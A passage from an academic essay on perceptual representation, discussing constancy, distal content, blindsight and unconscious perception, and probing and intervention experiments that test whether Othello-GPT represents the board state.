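Burge's case rests on the claim that vision scientists can't do without the notion of accuracy. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, thinks he has treated one research programme as representative of the whole science. David Marr, who shaped the computational study of vision, held that vision works properly when it produces a true description of the scene. Researchers in the more recent programme of active vision ask instead what a visual system enables an animal or a machine to do. They have built cameras that follow a moving suspect without identifying what they are following. Both programmes have had successes, but Marr's starts from the assumption that vision is for describing the world, so its success can't by itself establish this.

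Burge offers the constancies as independent evidence, but Springle argues that they are less objective than he needs. Results in size experiments depend on what the experimenter asks. People asked how big something really is are usually right or overestimate it, but when asked how big it looks, they often give a size somewhat below the true one, which psychologists call underconstancy. In 1902, Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that they looked parallel. They set the cords further apart at the far end, as if visual space contracted with distance.

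Carl Granrud has proposed that the two kinds of answer differ because children learn to reason about distance. He thinks things more than about 3 metres away look smaller to adults and children alike, but children learn to allow for this between the ages of 5 and 10. Children who couldn't yet reason about the effects of distance gave the same answers whether he asked about apparent or real size. Granrud concludes that size constancy at long range results from judgement. If so, someone who correctly says that a person 10 metres away is 1.8 metres tall is partly relying on thought, and their visual state may represent the person as slightly shorter. In *On Perceptual Constancy*, the philosopher Gary Hatfield concludes more broadly from evidence of this kind that perception aims only at enough stability to guide action and help us recognise things, not at full constancy.

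These findings are compatible with visual states having accuracy conditions. If someone 1.8 metres tall looks 1.7 metres tall, the visual state is wrong by 10 centimetres, and it can be wrong only if it attributes a height to the person. The findings are a better objection to the claim that the visual system's function is to represent sizes exactly. On Springle's reading, Burge needs that claim to show that accuracy is indispensable.

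Judgement is an unlikely explanation for constancy in frogs and toads, which Burge also counts as perceivers. Here Springle relies on Neander, who believes that toads represent their prey but concedes that the scientists who study toads' brains say little about content or error and more often ask whether the animal's response was appropriate. Springle suggests that perceptions might be more like instructions than descriptions. An instruction is appropriate if carrying it out would meet the animal's need. This account fits a toad that snaps at a worm, but it is less convincing for someone looking into an Ames room. The viewer has no need that depends on how tall the people inside are, but still sees their heights wrongly.

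### The worm or the light

Constancy may be useful even to someone who rejects Burge's line between perception and registration. A theory of content has to explain why a visual state represents an object in the world rather than the light or retinal image through which the object affects the eye. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. It is separate from the dispute over whether a frog represents its prey as food or as a small dark thing.

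Neander's version of teleosemantics illustrates the problem. The toad's midbrain contains T5(2) cells, which respond to small, elongated things moving along their length, as worms do. On Neander's view, these cells represent whatever the toad's visual system has the function of responding to when it activates them. But the system responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped retinal images. Natural selection favoured it for responding to worms in this way, so it seems to have the function of responding to both worms and images, and the cells seem to represent both.

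Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses size constancy to argue that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to an object rather than to its retinal image. The toad's cells normally respond to an object 1 centimetre high whether its image covers 2 degrees (at a distance of about 29 centimetres) or 32 degrees (at less than 2 centimetres). Whenever the system works as it did when selection favoured it, an object of the right kind is present, but the retinal image varies.

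An opponent could still say that the cells represent a long disjunction, such as *an image of 2 degrees when the eyes are set for one distance, or of 32 degrees when they are set for another*. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural (least disjunctive) of its normal causes and, if several are equally natural, the most immediate of them. Suppose an insect turns red when it has eaten potassium, and toads evolved to catch red ones because they need potassium. The toad's visual state then represents something red, not something rich in potassium.

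Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019), thinks Dretske had already found a better solution in 1986. On Dretske's account, several kinds of stimulation must lead to the same internal state. Constancy is one way to achieve this, and using two senses is another. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both could produce the same state, which then isn't specifically about the image or the noise. Dretske also had a different answer to the worry that the state represents a disjunction of these stimuli. If the rat can learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell, the list of stimuli that trigger the state has no fixed end. The snake is what they have in common, so Garson sees no need for a separate rule against disjunctive contents, and he considers such a rule ad hoc.

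In his 2022 reply, *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte rejects Garson's criticisms and argues that Dretske's solution faces two problems, one empirical and one about how a system's functions would change as it learned. At the least, the solution works only for states that an animal can learn to produce in response to new signs, and many early visual states may not be like that. If they aren't, we can't use Dretske's account to determine whether they represent objects or patterns of light.

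Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, points to a different weakness in Schulte's argument. Something about the light may stay constant when its intensity changes. A simple visual system might treat the brightest surface in view as white. A white surface and a grey one that reflects half as much light might send 6 and 3 units to the eye, and then 3 and 1.5 when the lamp dims. The white surface still sends the most light, and the system uses that relation to keep seeing it as white. The relation is present whenever the system correctly sees white, so the system seems to have the function of responding to that relation too.

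Something similar may hold for size. As a toad's prey approaches, the retinal angle and the distance signal both change, but the formula that combines them still gives the same height. Schulte can say that the prey's height is a more natural property than this combination of signals. Balthazar doubts that the object's property is always the more natural one, because the surface properties that determine colour are relational too, down to the energy levels of the surface's electrons. Height is a better case for Schulte than colour, because it is hard to say what the toad's changing signals have in common without mentioning the height of the object that produces them.

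## Blindsight: whether perception can be identified without settling consciousness

Burge thinks that people with blindsight have perceptions that involve constancies and belong to the whole individual, even though they are not conscious of what they perceive.

After damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), often from a stroke, some people say they see nothing in one region of the visual field but guess much better than chance about what is there. Block started from this condition, called blindsight, when he imagined a patient who guesses without prompting.

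The best-known patient is DB, whom Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied in the early 1970s. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes their tests. They flashed a light in his blind region and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been, but his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he pointed instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. In *The Anna Karenina Principle and Skepticism about Unconscious Perception*, Block (2016) notes that blindsight patients often make such choices with around 95 percent accuracy. Not everyone with a blind region has this ability. The patients in *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*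 scored close to 50 percent when they had to choose between two shapes or say whether anything was there.

If DB perceived the X unconsciously, then he perceived it and was not conscious of it. Both claims are open to doubt.

### The criterion problem

DB's denials are evidence that he was not conscious of the X, but people differ in how much they need to see before they say they saw something. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to detect a stimulus. Because vision is noisy, the strength of the visual system's response varies from trial to trial and is sometimes high when there is no stimulus. Suppose the strengths follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when there is no stimulus, and a stimulus raises the average to 1.5. The observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the size of this shift in standard deviations, so here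 d′ = 1.5.

The observer also has a criterion, a strength above which they say "seen". With a strict criterion of 2.0, the chance that they say "seen" when there is a stimulus is:

P("seen") = 1 − Φ(2.0 − 1.5) ≈ 0.31

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The observer therefore denies seeing the stimulus on 69 percent of the trials that contain one. In a two-way forced choice, such as saying which of two intervals contained the stimulus, they can simply pick the interval with the stronger response, so the criterion plays no part:

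P(correct) = Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ 0.86

The √2 appears because the observer compares two noisy responses. The next table shows the same observer's results under different criteria.

| Criterion | Says "seen" with a stimulus | Says "seen" without one | Correct in a two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (unbiased) | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% | 86% |
| 3.0 | 7% | 0.1% | 86% |

With a criterion of 3.0, the observer looks much like a blindsight patient, although their sensitivity hasn't changed.

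The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks this may explain many reports of unconscious perception. In *Consciousness and Criterion*, Phillips (2016) imagines paying someone $1 each time they correctly report a stimulus and fining them $100 for each false report. They will often deny that anything was there, but few people would conclude that the money had changed what they experienced. Patients may be strict about reporting a stimulus for less obvious reasons, such as low confidence, low mood or a criterion that suited their vision before the injury.

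We can't use signal detection theory to determine which responses come with an experience. In the example, a stimulus produces an average response of 1.5, which is below the criterion of 2.0. If experience begins only at the criterion, the observer detects most of these stimuli unconsciously. If it begins below the criterion, the observer could give the same answers while having faint experiences that they don't report.

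A strict criterion alone can't explain all the data on blindsight, however. Researchers can also calculate d′ from how often someone says "seen" with and without a stimulus. If only the criterion were unusual, this d′ would match the one from the forced choice, but for the patient GY it is lower. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. The difference did not appear when they showed barely visible stimuli to the monkeys' healthy side, so blindsight doesn't seem to be just ordinary vision near its limit. A 2022 review, *The nature of blindsight*, presents the result from GY as evidence that some information is available for choosing between stimuli but not for detecting them, and that this information is unconscious.

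The result is good evidence against a fixed, strict criterion, but a criterion that drifts from trial to trial could still produce it. Drift adds noise to yes-or-no answers but doesn't affect forced choices. In the example, if the criterion varied as much as the responses do, the sensitivity calculated from yes-or-no answers would fall from 1.5 to about 1.06. Phillips mentions that patients may have trouble adjusting their criterion between the damaged and healthy parts of the visual field, which might make it unstable. He would still need to show that it drifts enough to account for the difference.

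Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to avoid criteria altogether in experiments with healthy volunteers, which Peters describes in *Does unconscious perception really exist?*, a four-way debate published with Kentridge and colleagues in 2017. Each trial had two intervals, only one of which contained a faint target. Participants made a judgement about a target in both intervals and then bet on which judgement was correct. If they perceived targets unconsciously, they should have judged them better than chance without knowing which judgement to bet on. Peters and Lau found instead that as soon as people could judge the targets, they could also bet on the right interval. This suggests that unconscious perception is harder to produce in healthy people than many researchers assumed, but it doesn't show that blindsight patients are conscious of what they guess about.

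### Whether blindsight is perception

Burge says that blindsight involves constancies of motion, location and size. But Weiskrantz wrote in 2002 that he knew of no blindsight study that had tested for constancies, and later results mostly count against Burge. *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block, 2016) discusses several of them. The patient DB matched coloured stimuli by the wavelength of the light that reached his eye, not by the colour of the surface. GY could detect changes in the pattern of light over time but not changes in an object's position or shape. GY and another patient, MS, seemed to locate things only by sharp edges in brightness and sudden changes. By Burge's test, these abilities may be sensory registration rather than perception. They still require the patients' brains to carry and use information about the stimulus, and someone who bases content on biological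 function could say this is enough for representation.

*The nature of blindsight* describes another experiment with GY that shows why the two doubts are hard to resolve together. GY could say which way an arrow pointed without reporting any awareness of it. When the experimenters asked him to give the opposite answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left, he did no better than chance. This suggests that the information was unconscious, because it seemed to produce one automatic response that he couldn't redirect. But it also makes it less natural to say that GY himself perceived the arrow. If he had been able to reverse his answers, there would have been a stronger case that he perceived the arrow, but also more reason to suspect that he was dimly aware of it.

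In *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, Phillips (2018) turns this into a general dilemma, arguing that evidence strong enough to guarantee that a state is unconscious also undermines the reasons for attributing it to the individual. He hypothesizes that whatever makes a state a perception by the individual is also enough to make it conscious.

### The colour of an unseen disc

Norman, Akins, Kentridge and their colleagues tested the dilemma in healthy people in an experiment published in 2014. They showed a coloured disc for a few hundredths of a second at most, followed by a coloured ring that fitted exactly around the place where the disc had been, which can make the disc invisible. Between the disc and the ring, the lighting in the scene appeared to change, as if a shadow had moved across it. This change allowed them to use one kind of ring that sent the same light to the eye as the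 disc had but looked like a different surface in the new lighting, and another that sent different light but looked like the same surface.

Participants had to name the ring's colour as fast as possible. An unseen disc sped up their answers by about 25 milliseconds more when its surface colour matched the ring's than when only the light matched. The visual system had apparently allowed for the change in lighting, an ability called colour constancy. In a later test, the participants couldn't tell better than chance whether a disc had been present.

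Phillips accepts that this is arguably good evidence of an unconscious representation of the disc's surface colour, but denies that it shows perception by the individual. The disc may simply have prepared the visual system to process a ring of the same colour, without the disc's colour becoming available to the person. Similarly, people's pupils shrink in bright light, but nobody thinks of this as something people do with what they have perceived.

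Kentridge replies in the 2017 debate that unseen stimuli can influence much more than this. In other experiments they have started or stopped a response, shifted attention and switched people between tasks. These effects depend on what the person has set out to do, since a colour affects which button someone presses only if they have agreed to press buttons according to colour. Kentridge thinks this makes the processing the individual's own. He concedes that people can use seen stimuli more flexibly, for example to make a new plan, and that the influence of the unseen disc is probably automatic. Most of his examples also don't involve constancies, so he has to combine evidence of constancy from one experiment with evidence of wider influence from others.

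If perceiving something requires being able to make a direct judgement about it, as Peters proposes, then nobody in the experiment perceived the disc. If someone could make such a judgement, Phillips could ask whether they experienced the disc faintly but had a strict criterion for reporting it.

### What "by the individual" requires

In the standard example of perception, the individual can use what they perceive in deciding what to do. Phillips treats this availability as a reason for attributing a perception to the individual, not as a strict requirement. When it is missing, he sees no positive reason to make the attribution. Block thinks there can be other reasons, such as a connection with the person's values or understanding.

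Block's example uses continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing coloured shapes shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness, sometimes for minutes. In a 2006 experiment, the hidden pictures were a nude on one side and a scrambled nude on the other. Participants then judged the tilt of a faint striped patch, which people do better where they are already paying attention. Most heterosexual men did better on the side where a female nude had been and worse where a male nude had been. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a difference between the two sides. According to Block, an effect that reflects someone's sexual preferences belongs to the person and not just to their visual system.

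Phillips replies that people's pupils also respond to erotic pictures according to their preferences, and he regards this response as automatic. Block answers that attention and imagination influence pupils too, so they are a poor example of a simple reflex. That may be right, but it doesn't show that a response belongs to the person whenever it reflects their preferences. Someone who loves lemons might salivate more at the smell of one, and we wouldn't normally count the salivating as something they do. Block also admits that he knows of no other experiment where unconscious perception reveals personal preferences so strongly.

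Patient DF is a more persuasive case, because she acts on purpose. Brain damage left her able to see colours and textures but not shapes or orientations. She was close to chance at saying which way a slot was tilted or at turning a card to match it, yet she could post the card through the slot almost as accurately as other people. Block thinks the representations of orientation belong to DF because they guide her actions. Video showed her turning the card well before her hand reached the slot, which counts against some critics' suspicion that she succeeded by trial and error.

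Phillips compares this kind of guidance to an automatic pilot. On this view, DF chose to post the card, and a visual system that she doesn't control worked out the angle. *Does perceiving require perceptual experience?* points out that the same questions about what belongs to the person arise if the debate moves to everyday reaching and grasping, as Block proposes. But DF's case is still more favourable to Block than the eye-steadying reflex would be. Posting the card was her aim, and she achieved it only because something in her brain registered the tilt of the slot. Whether this is enough depends on whether an individual has to control how they use a representation, or only has to benefit from it in doing what they intend.

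By 2017, Block had come to doubt that this question always has an answer. He thinks some areas of vision have a fairly clear boundary between conscious and unconscious states. For example, two colours that alternate more than about ten times a second look like one steady colour, although cells in the retina and V1 still respond to the flicker. He sees no equally clear boundary between states of the person and states of a subsystem. If he is right, Phillips can't assume that the two boundaries coincide, but Block's own claim that some unconscious states are perceptions by the individual also depends partly on how we decide to use the words.

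### Twenty-four ways not to see

Block has another argument that does not depend on any single case. He cites a review by Bruno Breitmeyer that describes 24 ways of producing unconscious visual processing in healthy people. Phillips objects to different experiments for different reasons, and Block finds it unlikely that each of the 24 methods has its own fatal flaw. Even if each method independently had a 90 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all of them were flawed would be only about 8 percent.

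These methods may not be independent, though, because many rely on the same kinds of report and the same criteria for deciding who was unaware. Phillips's dilemma also gives one reason to expect problems with all of them, because the better an experiment removes signs of awareness, the less its participants can do with the stimulus.

In one of Block's favourite examples, experimenters briefly show a red face on a green background to one eye and a green face on a red background to the other. The colours can fuse so that people see only a yellow square. In an experiment that showed faces and houses this way, participants reported a uniform field on about 95 percent of trials with opposite colours. When asked to choose between "face" and "house", they were right 52.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. A strict criterion for reporting what they saw is therefore a much less plausible explanation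 here than in blindsight. Brain scans still showed activity, though weaker, in much the same areas as when people saw the pictures. But since the participants could hardly use this information even to guess, it is harder to argue that they themselves perceived the faces.

Others have argued that sceptics about unconscious perception have to prove more than believers because it is already part of both psychology and common sense. In a reply to Berger and Mylopoulos, Phillips quotes their warning that the sceptic would have to reinterpret "huge swaths of experimental results". But psychologists could reinterpret these results without discarding them, since the reaction times and brain scans would stay the same even if psychologists no longer described them as measures of perception.

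### Definitions that leave experience out

Kentridge wanted to define perception without deciding in advance whether it could be unconscious. He started from a dictionary definition, "the process of becoming aware of physical objects" and other phenomena through the senses. From this he derived a working definition of visual perception as the process by which we become acquainted with the visual properties of objects in the world. He argued that people perceived the unseen disc by this definition, because their visual systems represented its surface colour and not just the light it sent to the eye.

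Phillips objects that "aware" and "acquainted" arguably already imply consciousness. If they have their ordinary meanings, the definition excludes the unseen disc. If they don't, Kentridge needs to explain what they mean.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer avoids such words by defining visual perception as gaining knowledge about the environment from light. He says he deliberately left out experience because vision without awareness is logically possible. Phillips asks how Palmer could know this before he had defined vision. If vision without awareness is possible only because of Palmer's definition, we need another reason to think the definition captures what people ordinarily mean by perception.

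Scientists can reply that ordinary meaning isn't their concern and that perception is whatever natural process their research uncovers. Phillips answers with an analogy from the philosopher Mark Johnston. For a chemist, a single atom of the element gold counts as gold. But a single atom isn't golden, so one might say the element makes up gold in the everyday sense only when there is enough of it to have gold's familiar appearance. Similarly, psychologists might discover a process that can be conscious or unconscious but amounts to perception in the everyday sense only when it is conscious.

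In a 2026 article in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, Cheng defends a functional definition of perception against Phillips. On this definition, a cognitive process is perceptual if it selects information, represents the world and guides behaviour, whether or not any experience comes with it. Representing the world means having an internal state that carries information about the world and guides behaviour and cognition. An experimenter can check for all of this without knowing what the person experienced, and blindsight seems to meet the definition easily.

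Cheng also objects that Phillips's view excludes well-supported cases of unconscious perceptual processing. But Phillips can accept that the processing occurs and deny that it amounts to perception, so these cases count against him only if we already accept something like Cheng's definition. That definition may also include too much. A burst in a cricket's AN2 neuron carries information about ultrasound and guides the cricket's turn, so whether it counts as part of a perception depends on what we mean by a "cognitive" process. Cheng's definition gives researchers a clear and useful category, but it doesn't show that Phillips is wrong about perception in the ordinary sense.

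### What better methods can settle

Some of the disagreement comes from weak experiments, and researchers have recently tried to agree on stronger ones. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) report ten recommendations from discussions among 32 researchers who hold different theories of consciousness. At least two thirds of the group supported each recommendation.

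They recommend asking participants what they experienced and giving them a forced choice about the feature under study, on the same trials as the main task where possible. A separate test at the end may miss awareness because people are tired or have stopped trying. The experiment with the unseen disc may have this weakness, because its detection test came after the main task. For reports of experience, most of the group preferred a scale from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" to a clear image, and most thought a brief glimpse should not count as being unaware. They also recommend including trials with no stimulus and using enough trials to detect weak awareness. In 12 earlier studies, researchers used an average of about 335 trials to look for an effect of the stimulus but only about 82 to check whether people were aware of it.

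Another recommendation concerns discarding participants who seem to have been aware of the stimulus. No test of awareness is perfect, so some participants who were aware will do badly on it by chance and stay in the sample. Their results can then make a conscious effect look unconscious. Phillips had raised this problem about a 2012 study in which hidden sums such as "9 − 3 − 4" seemed to help people read out the answer, "2", more quickly. The researchers had excluded 60 percent of their participants, which suggests that many people could see the sums.

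Researchers can use better methods to find mistakes of this kind, but they would still not know what to conclude when someone denies seeing a stimulus and still guesses correctly about it. Stockart and colleagues accept that this may be unconscious processing or unreported experience, and that there is currently no definitive way to tell which. In a commentary, *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips expects only modest progress even if every laboratory follows all ten recommendations. Researchers would still disagree about how sensitivity and criteria relate to consciousness, including in cases of blindsight, and about whether someone can have an experience whose content isn't available for report. Block thinks such experiences are possible, which makes it harder for him to treat anyone's denial as proof that they experienced nothing.

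Both sides of this dispute can agree on how much information DB's guesses or GY's brain activity carry about a stimulus, and on how that information affects behaviour. Phillips and Block both accept that the unseen disc was represented unconsciously, and disagree only about whether that representation was a perception by the individual. Even if the disc caused a fleeting experience that nobody could report, the differences in reaction time would still be evidence that the visual system had represented its surface colour. The evidence about the arrow is weaker, because GY's correct answers show that his brain used information about its direction but not that any constancy was involved. A teleosemanticist may already call this representation, while Burge would ask whether GY could still tell the arrow's direction when its image on the retina changed.

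## The board state in Othello-GPT: tests for representation in a trained network

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, because a computer calculates them all. They can also change only the activations that carry a particular piece of information and see whether the network's output changes. Nobody can do either with GY's brain while he guesses which way an arrow points. Researchers have done both with Othello-GPT, a small network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello.

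### Learning from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

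Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). They trained it only to predict the next move, on data that didn't include the rules or any description of the board. One version learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

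Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still predicted an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time on the ordinary test games. Yetman uses this result against the view that such networks are only look-up tables, which return stored outputs for stored inputs. But good performance doesn't show how a system achieves it. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point. She may have used a map, but she could also have tried every route or turned right at every opportunity.

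### Reading the board with a probe

To look inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes. They ran Othello-GPT on many partial games and saved the 512 activations that a given layer produced after the latest move. A conventional program can work out the true board from the moves. For each square, a probe then learned to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The simplest probe is linear:

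p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights. Multiplying them gives one score for each of the three answers, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W to make the correct answers more probable, while Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on positions it wasn't trained on.

Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. Li and colleagues then tried a slightly more complex probe, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle. Its error rate at the seventh layer was 1.7 percent.

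### Why an accurate probe is weak evidence

A low error rate does show that the activations carry information about the board. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the probe's average loss, L, to set a lower limit on how much. The loss measures how surprising the correct answers are, given the probabilities that the probe assigned to them. If B is the state of a square and A is the activations, then:

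I(B, A) ≥ H(B) − L

If a square is equally likely to be black, white or empty, its entropy H(B) is about 1.58 bits. If the probe's average loss is 0.10 bits, the activations carry at least 1.48 bits of information about the square.

However, the list of moves carries at least as much. The network computes its activations from the moves, M, and processing can't add information about something that wasn't already in the input:

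I(B, A) ≤ I(B, M) = H(B)

The last step holds because the moves completely determine the board. By this measure, nothing inside Othello-GPT can improve on the raw list of moves. Baker and colleagues point out that processing can still make information more usable by changing its form so that a simpler reader can extract it. The signals leaving the eye already carry information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting that information takes much of the visual system.

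An accurate probe may have computed the board state itself. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a probe that recovers the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations and learns the rules of Othello during its own training. This probe could predict the board correctly even if Othello-GPT didn't represent it.

To check whether the probe was computing the board itself, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. This probe had an error rate of 26.2 percent at the seventh layer. The rate should have been lower if a probe could easily compute the board on its own, although random weights may also leave the moves in a form that is harder to read.

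Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews other checks. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, in which the researcher assigns labels at random, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. A probe that scored 97 percent on real parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels, for example, would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and much of its success might come from memorisation. They found that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones. Control tasks work best for properties of single words, and it is less clear how to design one for a larger structure such as a whole board. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much usable information the activations provide beyond some baseline. For Othello-GPT, an obvious baseline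 would be the list of moves.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. To measure how much information the activations carry, they should use the best probe available, however complex. But they have reason to prefer a simple probe if they want to know what the rest of the network could extract. Yetman compares the simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the rest of the network to an adult. If the child can follow the clues, the adult surely can too, but the adult might still manage if the child gets stuck.

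None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on examples that all had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They took a partial game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square matched the change, then let the network finish its calculation.

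The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers. When they changed a square at only one layer, later layers sometimes restored the original reading, presumably because they could still draw on activations from earlier in the game.

To score the edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

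This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. The researchers chose each edit only for its effect on the probe, which plays no part in predicting moves. If the probe had computed the board itself from activations that the network used in some other way, we would have had no reason to expect the predictions to fit the altered board so closely.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. The following year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported a simpler, linear code in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to predict whether each square was empty, held by the player whose turn it was ("mine") or held by the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

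A little arithmetic shows why linear probes had failed with black and white. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then:

c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t in any proportion, but it can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour from this code. It can still recognise empty squares. About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' positions were empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76 percent of the time. The best linear probes for black and white managed 75 to 80 percent.

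The new code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and the label "mine" refers to a different player after each turn. "Held by the player about to move" would be just as accurate, without suggesting that the network has a point of view or takes a side. Nanda and colleagues draw a lesson about a different kind of projection, the assumption that black and white was the natural way to describe the board, which had hidden the simpler code.

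They also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be predicted correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board could be read correctly. The network may rely on shortcuts at this stage, when few squares are empty and a move to any of them is more likely to be legal. Edits still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to make its predictions.

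These experiments meet the causal standard that Baker and colleagues set out in their 2026 review. To show that a language model uses an internal state as a representation of a concept, researchers have to show that intervening on the state changes the model's outputs in predictable ways. It isn't enough that the state correlates with the concept or that someone could easily extract the concept from it, because the state may still play no part in what the model does.

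But Baker and colleagues add that a causal role may not settle what a state represents or in what format. Philosophers dispute what a frog represents when it snaps at its prey, for example, and Othello-GPT raises a similar problem. Edits based on black and white worked almost as well as edits based on "mine" and "yours", because the two descriptions are equivalent once we know whose turn it is. The case for "mine" and "yours" is instead that the code is simpler on this reading, parts of the network attend only to one player's moves, and the rules for legal moves depend on whose discs are where, whatever their colour.

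### Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

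Her test for use is to reduce the information about one property without changing the rest, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way. If a model is completing "the man with the children" and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should choose between "is" and "are" less reliably. If it switched to "was" and "were" instead, the edit probably disturbed something else. Similarly, changing one square in Othello-GPT should affect only the moves that depend on that square, and the low number of mistakes after the edits suggests that it mostly does.

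To test for misrepresentation, Harding would correct a suspected error and see whether the output improves. When Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, a researcher could look for a square that the probe reads wrongly, correct the activations for that square and check whether the prediction becomes legal. Li and colleagues did the reverse by editing the activations to give a false reading of one square, and the network predicted moves that would be legal if the reading were true. This is good evidence that the activations can misrepresent the board, at least when an experimenter interferes.

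Yetman wants a definition that answers Ramsey's complaint about calling every causal intermediary in a network a representation. Ramsey warned that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
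- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- Role: the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman argues that Othello-GPT meets all four. The probes show that the network has the information, and the success of linear probes makes it likely that later layers can extract it. The network predicts legal moves in games it has never seen, and the edits show that the board states help produce those predictions. Yetman says explicitly that none of this requires the states to be conscious or open to introspection.

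Yetman's list leaves out misrepresentation. Harding includes it because a theory of representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will keep getting lost if they hold it upside down, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine if they stay on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which deals specifically with beliefs, also treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

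These examples show that we can't infer from a failure that a representation is wrong. But they don't show that something could be a representation without being capable of error. The highway map is itself inaccurate, so that example depends on maps being capable of error. Yetman also mentions that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. But someone who knows that it is raining has a belief that could have been false, in which case it wouldn't have been knowledge. So Harding's third criterion still seems worth keeping as a requirement on what counts as a representation, though not as an explanation of every failure.

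Yetman's conditions may also be too weak to satisfy Ramsey. A burst in a cricket's AN2 neuron carries information about ultrasound, and the cricket's brain uses it to produce a fairly reliable escape. The burst seems to meet all four conditions, but Ramsey would call the neuron a relay. Yetman may not object, since Yetman lists feature detectors among typical representations.

The board states are less like a relay than the AN2 bursts are. More spikes in AN2 produce a larger turn away from the sound, but no particular move goes with a white disc on E6. Changing that disc may make several moves legal, make others illegal or have no effect, depending on the other discs. Someone who thinks a representation must be somewhat independent of any single behaviour therefore has a better reason to count the board states as representations than the bursts. Ramsey himself accepts internal models that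 a system uses to work out facts, which is at least roughly how Othello-GPT seems to use the board.

### Can training supply a function?

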